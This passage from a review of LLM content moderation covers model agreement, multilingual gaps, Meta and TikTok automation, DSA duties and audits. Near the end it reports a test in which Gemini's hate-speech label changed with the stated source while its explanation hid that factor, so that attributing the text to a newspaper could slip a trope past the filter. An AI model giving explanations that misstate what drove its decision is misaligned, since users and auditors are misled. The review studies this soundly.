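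A written policy probably removes part of the disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the full Bluesky rules, and the models usually chose the same label. Their agreement was 0.78 (1 is perfect) on posts that Bluesky had already labelled and higher on the other posts. The two studies used different models and material, so the comparison is only suggestive.

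Two models can agree with each other but disagree with the people who wrote the policy, and a single model can repeat the same mistake every time. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured these kinds of agreement separately on 3,000 tweets. They ran seven LLMs three times under each of twelve task designs, which differed, for instance, in whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

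| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same model, same design, repeated runs | median kappa 0.91 |
| Same model, different designs | median kappa 0.76 |
| Model against the majority of human raters | median kappa 0.54 |
| Different models, same tweets | GPT-5.4 labelled 19 percent as hate speech, GPT-4o-mini 40 percent |

Inconsistency between runs, which had worried Techdirt, was a fairly small problem for six of the seven models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested. Seemingly trivial choices about how to present the task changed more labels than rerunning the model did. A vendor that reports only its model's consistency between runs therefore gives little evidence that the labels are right.

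There is less evidence about how often models agree with experts. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts themselves and acknowledge that they had no expert moderators. Willner, who is an expert, compared GPT-4's decisions with his own, but the comparison is documented in too little detail to support firm conclusions.

Polling several models would not replace expert checks. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck cases that all four of their models got wrong, 9.5 times as many as expected if the models' errors were independent. Nearly all were attacks on individuals or on unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts these as abuse but not as hate speech, and all four models applied a broader definition.

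### Other languages and cultures

Bernard wrote in 2025 that the effects of LLMs on moderation across countries and cultures "have yet to be measured". Sabadin, Harding and Kingston have since measured some of these effects in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which tested five open systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a list of keywords to two current "guard models", language models built to screen text for harm. The test cases paired harmful and harmless sentences that looked alike, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used in solidarity.

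In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker at separating harmful from harmless sentences. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened. The test covered open systems but not the largest commercial LLMs, which might do better.

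Sabadin and colleagues also warn that platforms' error reports might mislead if they count only false positives. A system that understands little of a language may flag very few posts in it, and so appear to treat that language well while leaving its speakers unprotected. The researchers, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, propose that systems should recognise what a message does, such as demanding secrecy from a child, and pay less attention to its vocabulary. They have not yet tested whether this would narrow the gap.

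The usual explanation for poor performance is a shortage of training data. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), an American advocacy group, gave this explanation for the four languages it studied: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which draws on interviews with 22 AI specialists who work on the same languages, identifies other causes. Social media companies restrict researchers' access to data, and standard methods for preparing text, designed mainly for English, fail to handle the complexity of these languages and lead to serious errors.

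Language coverage is thinnest in Africa, which has more than 2,000 languages. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) cites a study in which only 42 African languages had a meaningful presence in the language models reviewed, and the models handled just four with any consistency. The study compared general language ability, so it doesn't include a moderation error rate. Where safety tests do exist, they may overstate how well models perform. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, found that they often rely on text translated from English, which is unlikely to contain local slurs or coded insults.

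Bernard's statement is now too broad as a claim about accuracy on test sentences, but it is still true of what happens to speakers of these languages when a platform replaces its moderators with an LLM.

### Is accuracy the right measure?

All these error rates depend on human labels, and people often disagree about what a rule means. In *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), Tao Huang argues from this disagreement that accuracy should not be the main measure. Huang accepts that platforms should decide easy cases, which have clear answers, accurately, quickly and openly. Hard cases involve complicated facts, vague rules or conflicts of values, and reasonable people may never agree on them. Huang notes that the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in twenty years, with dissenting opinions in 26.

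Huang argues that platforms need legitimacy to justify their power in hard cases, because nobody can establish which decision is right. Legitimacy comes from giving good reasons and letting users take part. Huang therefore thinks LLMs should mainly sort hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions, gather context for human reviewers and help users participate, and considers the effort spent on making them more accurate largely misdirected.

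Majumdar and colleagues' work supports the premise. Most of the posts they studied had an answer that two members of the team could both see, but a minority did not. When the two labelled all 4,000 posts in the collection, their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81. When they then judged which model had decided better on posts where Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had disagreed, their kappa fell to 0.27.

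But many of the errors that researchers have measured are errors under the platform's own rules. If a platform permits counterspeech, for example, removing it is a mistake. Under any policy that protects both women and trans people, it is also a mistake to treat the same insult as hate speech against one group and a private grievance against the other. Huang agrees that a system with 99.99 percent accuracy would be worrying if minorities suffered most of the remaining errors. Checking for this requires measuring accuracy separately for each group.

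Sorting cases by difficulty may also be harder than Huang suggests. Huang lists child sexual abuse material among the kinds of content that generally need little context, which should make it easier to judge. But the Facebook employees in Willner's test, who worked on such images, disagreed more often than they agreed.

Platforms can use a model's stated confidence to choose which posts people review, but it works unevenly. In Wang and Song's test, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well for DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax gave 84 percent of its wrong answers a confidence of at least 0.9, so a platform that sent only low-confidence posts to people would have missed most of the model's errors. Reiter and colleagues found that confidence predicted whether a model would repeat its answer better than it predicted whether people would agree with it. A platform has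 to measure a particular model's accuracy against people's labels before it can know whether the model can pick out the hard cases.

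## What does automation change for moderators, users and regulators?

Meta and TikTok were already moving moderation work from people to AI while researchers were still measuring how well LLMs do it. Bernard cited Meta's plan to get second opinions from LLMs and TikTok's August 2025 announcement that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems, as part of a plan to strengthen its "global operating model for trust and safety". Both companies have since gone much further in shifting moderation to AI.

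### Moderators

Bernard's only figure for the size of the outsourced workforce is one person's guess, made at the TrustCon convention in 2023, that there were about 100,000 first-level moderators. He got better evidence of the trend from an executive at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, who said its moderation revenue had been flat for a few years and clients had moved work to cheaper countries. So these jobs were under pressure before platforms had LLMs that could do them.

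Meta (2026) announced in March that it would reduce its reliance on outside vendors over the next few years, as AI systems proved consistently better than its current methods. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

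The change was faster than "the next few years" suggests. LLMs had taken over roughly half of human review requests at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Meta planned to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Financial Times expected savings of billions of dollars a year, though Meta said its reason was quality. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also gives the figure of one half. The 90 percent in that headline is easy to misread as a share of jobs, but The Decoder applies it to review requests for some types of content.

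*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60 percent, but cancelled a second wave of company-wide layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. Its moderation teams had already shrunk. In November, employees told the Guardian that moderation was running on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

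TikTok has repeatedly proposed job cuts in Dublin, the centre of its trust and safety operations. In March 2025 it told the Irish government that it planned to cut about 300 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff in the city, according to InternetUA's *TikTok планує скоротити 300 працівників у європейському центрі в Дубліні* (2026). In July 2026 it proposed a second reduction of about the same size. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that the company would also create 320 posts, which implies that it planned to cut about 620 existing ones. Weeks later TikTok announced plans for more layoffs, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026). It had also cut trust and safety staff in Singapore that summer, and The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*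 (2026) cited media reports of cuts in Malaysia and Indonesia. By November some of the dismissed workers were fighting back, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

AI does not account for all of these losses. TikTok's July plan included moving quality checks from Dublin to other regional centres. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reported that the layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that the platforms were relocating part of the work as well as turning to AI. A job lost in Dublin may therefore have been automated or given to a cheaper moderator. The news reports describe cuts at particular offices and teams, so they can't be used to work out how many moderators either company still has.

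The best argument for automation, for the people in these jobs, is that some of the work is harmful. Meta listed repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks it wants AI to take over. EFF accepts this argument but points out that the people hired to train AI models face a similar problem. Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, and people will probably have to label new kinds of abuse. Fewer people would then see the worst posts, but they might work for the same outsourcing firms that Bernard found moving into labelling.

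Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who says that people object when moderators are traumatised, then object to the lost jobs and accountability when AI takes over. But there are other ways to reduce the harm to moderators. Bernard reported in 2023 that Teleperformance, an outsourcing firm, had said it would stop moderating after bad publicity about its workers' exposure to traumatic material. It reversed the decision, promised to do more for their health and appointed a safety advisory board. Bernard gave no evidence of how well these measures worked. Still, a platform that automates mainly to protect its moderators could also pay for better care for those who remain and those it lays off.

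### Users

Matthew Katsaros, whose talk Bernard reported, studies procedural justice in moderation, the idea that people obey rules more willingly when they think the rules and the process are fair. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues contrast this approach with the usual one of punishing people who break the rules. In *Online Content Moderation*, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) asked whether procedural justice needs "a human face".

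At Stanford, Katsaros described an "LLM trust deficit". Several studies since 2022 had found that people broadly considered automated moderation less trustworthy than human moderation. Bernard noted that the automation in these studies was not necessarily an LLM. The studies therefore don't establish a trust deficit for LLMs, because people may react differently to a system that can discuss its decision with them.

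Katsaros's team then tested LLMs directly. Participants played users whose posts had been removed. Some had an LLM as the moderator, and some could ask one of several LLM-based agents for help. Participants again rated LLM moderators below human ones. The team concluded that LLMs could instead build trust by explaining decisions and helping users understand the platform's policy and processes. Bernard gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so readers can't tell from his account whether a good explanation can make up for distrust of an LLM's decision. The participants also had nothing to lose, unlike a shopkeeper whose account brings in customers.

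Other experiments suggest that the distrust depends on the circumstances. In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) put participants on a simulated social network for two days and showed them moderated comments that were either plainly harsh or ambiguous. The site attributed the moderation to other users, an automated system or nobody in particular. Cornell University's account of its research on such a site, *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* (Newswise), reports that people's views of a decision depended on both how heated the comment was and whether the moderator was human. In an experiment with 676 participants, researchers at Penn State found that telling people a machine was involved could improve trust, and letting them make suggestions to it seemed to help more.

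Meta now uses an LLM to explain moderation decisions, as Katsaros recommends. Its support assistant, launched widely in March 2026, can help users see why Meta took down a post, how to appeal and what happens next. Meta reports that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but they may not be typical users. Alongside the assistant, Meta also uses LLMs as moderators, a use that participants in Katsaros's study distrusted. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees told the Guardian that it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could fix a mistake, and an explanation is of little use to people who can't get a wrong decision reversed.

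Meta employees said that the company's automated moderation systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes on English posts and 100 on Amharic posts, while an AI system makes 720 and 150. The system makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but 50 percent more in Amharic. Meta's figures suggest that results also vary by category. In March it reported that AI had cut mistakes by more than 60 percent in one category, adult sexual solicitation. If the tests are comparable, an average reduction of 13 percent means that the gains in other categories were much smaller, and some categories may have got worse.

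*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count doesn't show that AI caused the rise or that the takedowns were mistakes, and it could have grown because more people reported to the group.

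### What EU law requires

The DSA allows a platform to let software remove posts without a person looking at them first. It then imposes several duties on the platform:

- **Error rates.** Under Article 15, a platform's public reports must describe its automated moderation and include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language, and to state how many people they assign to moderation in each.
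- **Reasons.** Article 17 entitles a user whose post the platform removes or restricts to a clear and specific explanation. It must cover the facts, the rule and any use of automation in the decision.
- **Appeals.** Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone.

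The duty on appeals covers single posts as well as disabled accounts, which Meta gave as its example of work for people. But "supervise" is open to interpretation. A platform might have an LLM draft thousands of replies while an employee checks a few. EFF goes further than the law and asks that human moderators promptly evaluate and decide every appeal.

Article 15 does not itself specify which measure of error a platform should use, and the choice can make the same model look accurate or inaccurate. As the Bluesky test showed, a model can wrongly flag very few of the allowed posts even though most of its flags are wrong. EFF cites leaked Meta documents in which algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". That could mean that the algorithms deleted 77 percent of nonviolent Arabic posts, or that 77 percent of the Arabic posts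 they deleted were nonviolent.

In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) note that the DSA also requires platforms to submit their stated reasons to a public database and to give approved researchers access to some internal data. They credit the law with covering enforcement as well as written policy, but find that it offers little guidance on what to do when the two differ.

### What platforms tell regulators

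Bernard's articles on the largest platforms' systemic risk reports are useful evidence of how much outsiders can learn when platforms describe their own systems. The articles are not about LLM moderation, so applying them to it is an inference.

Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, found that Meta organised its Facebook report around 19 "problem areas", most of which matched its existing rules for users. Meta mainly described risks that arise when users break those rules, and said much less about risks from the design of its products. Bernard thought this amounted to "putting its thumb on the scale", since Meta was measuring itself on problems it already worked on. He acknowledged that the European Commission had given platforms little direction.

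If Meta kept this approach, its reports could present an LLM mainly as a remedy for users' bad behaviour and pay little attention to the harm the LLM itself causes, though one of the 19 areas, "voice and free expression", is an obvious place to discuss wrongful removals. Google's report came closer to what LLM moderation needs. Almost half of its 40 risks concerned the design and functioning of its services, and it covered AI systems that don't work as expected.

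Google's auditor, EY, approved its assessment but asked for enough documentation to let auditors repeat the scoring of each risk. Google promised to explain its scores better. Comparable records for an LLM moderator would have to include the exact policy text, the prompt, the model version and the test posts, because small changes in the task can alter many labels. Meta, for example, told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. Without records from before and after the switch, an auditor could not tell whether a rise in removals came from the new model or from a change in users' behaviour.

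X seemed to judge its safeguards only by counting valid user reports and false positives, which its auditor, FTI, considered insufficient. X also admitted in its report that it had no conclusive research on whether its detection models limited some communities' speech more than others'.

A year later, in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, Bernard (2025) reviewed the next reports from the same platforms and LinkedIn. None of the platforms appeared to be fully open about its data and calculations, which he thought made public auditing impossible. He also found that YouTube removed a quarter as many comments for hate speech in early 2025 as in spring 2024, but slightly more videos. Bernard thought this raised questions about changes in enforcement, which could not be resolved from the figures. Automated moderation will produce many more such unexplained changes if platforms change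 models without disclosing it.

### How far should LLMs decide?

Civil society groups have mostly argued for keeping LLMs in supporting roles. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), concludes that LLMs are best used for tasks other than removing content. They could sort simple cases, give moderators a second opinion, explain decisions, speed up appeals and look for systematic errors. The report's primary author, Marlena Wisniak, whom Hendrix interviewed in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (2025), consulted widely for it, including with Willner and Meta's human rights team.

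ECNL also warns of an "algorithmic monoculture". Most platforms adapt one of a few general models, so a developer's choice in training can affect what people may post on many sites. Few smaller platforms can afford to build their own model, as Meta can. The measured disagreements between vendors' systems suggest that they don't yet follow a single norm. But platforms that build on the same model are likely to share its mistakes, so a user wrongly removed from one may also be wrongly removed from another.

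EFF's first recommendation, from July 2026, is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Meta's plans for that year already went beyond that limit. Companies could automate heavily and still meet EFF's other requests, which are to disclose when and how they use automation, check it regularly for bias, audit outside vendors and publish assessments of its effects on human rights. EFF asks for particular attention to conflict zones and languages with little training data. It is warier of governments, and asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour particular speech.

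Keydar and colleagues want regulators to do more. Their argument draws on the legal distinction between a rule, such as "Do not exceed 50 miles an hour", which settles in advance what counts as a violation, and a standard, such as "Do not drive recklessly", which leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it. Facebook spent years turning its hate speech policy into detailed rules, but they argue that an LLM applies those rules more like a standard, weighing context in ways the policy never spelled out. They call this "rules by the millions", because the patterns a model learned in training act together like a vast number of tiny rules that nobody can read. They recommend independent regulators with expertise in AI, and compulsory audits with public results.

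Oversight of this kind would meet some resistance. In an early case before Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, Facebook argued that the Board should consider the outcome and that it was irrelevant whether a person or a program had removed the post.

Like LLMs, human moderators use hidden discretion when they apply written rules, and they rarely have time to write out their reasons for each post. An LLM can write a paragraph of justification for every decision. Defenders of LLM moderation can fairly say that this gives users more to contest than a notice that they broke the rules, but Keydar and colleagues argue that the paragraph gives only an impression of explainability.

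In an experiment that supports their view, they gave Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and a statement that repeated an antisemitic trope about Jewish ownership of the media. Gemini labelled the statement hate speech. The label changed to "not hate speech" when they attributed the statement to the New York Times, and changed back when they attributed it to Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. They interpret this as a consistent sensitivity to context, somewhat like a judge's discretion.

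The Bannon and New York Times versions differed only in their source, but Gemini's explanations never mentioned it. In those explanations, the Bannon version promoted an antisemitic trope, while the New York Times version made a claim about ownership without expressing hatred. Anyone who read just one explanation would not have learned that the source changed the decision, or that adding a newspaper's name might get the trope past the filter. The test was small and used a very short policy, and a rule about quoted claims might have led to different labels.

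A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its decision. A user can check whether the rule exists and whether the reason fits the post, and can contest the removal if either check fails. Regulators need to know what drives the decisions. To find out, they would have to repeat the test Keydar and colleagues ran, but on a much larger scale, changing one detail of a post at a time and recording when the label changes. These tests are far easier to run on a model than on human moderators, if the platform gives auditors access to the system it actually uses.
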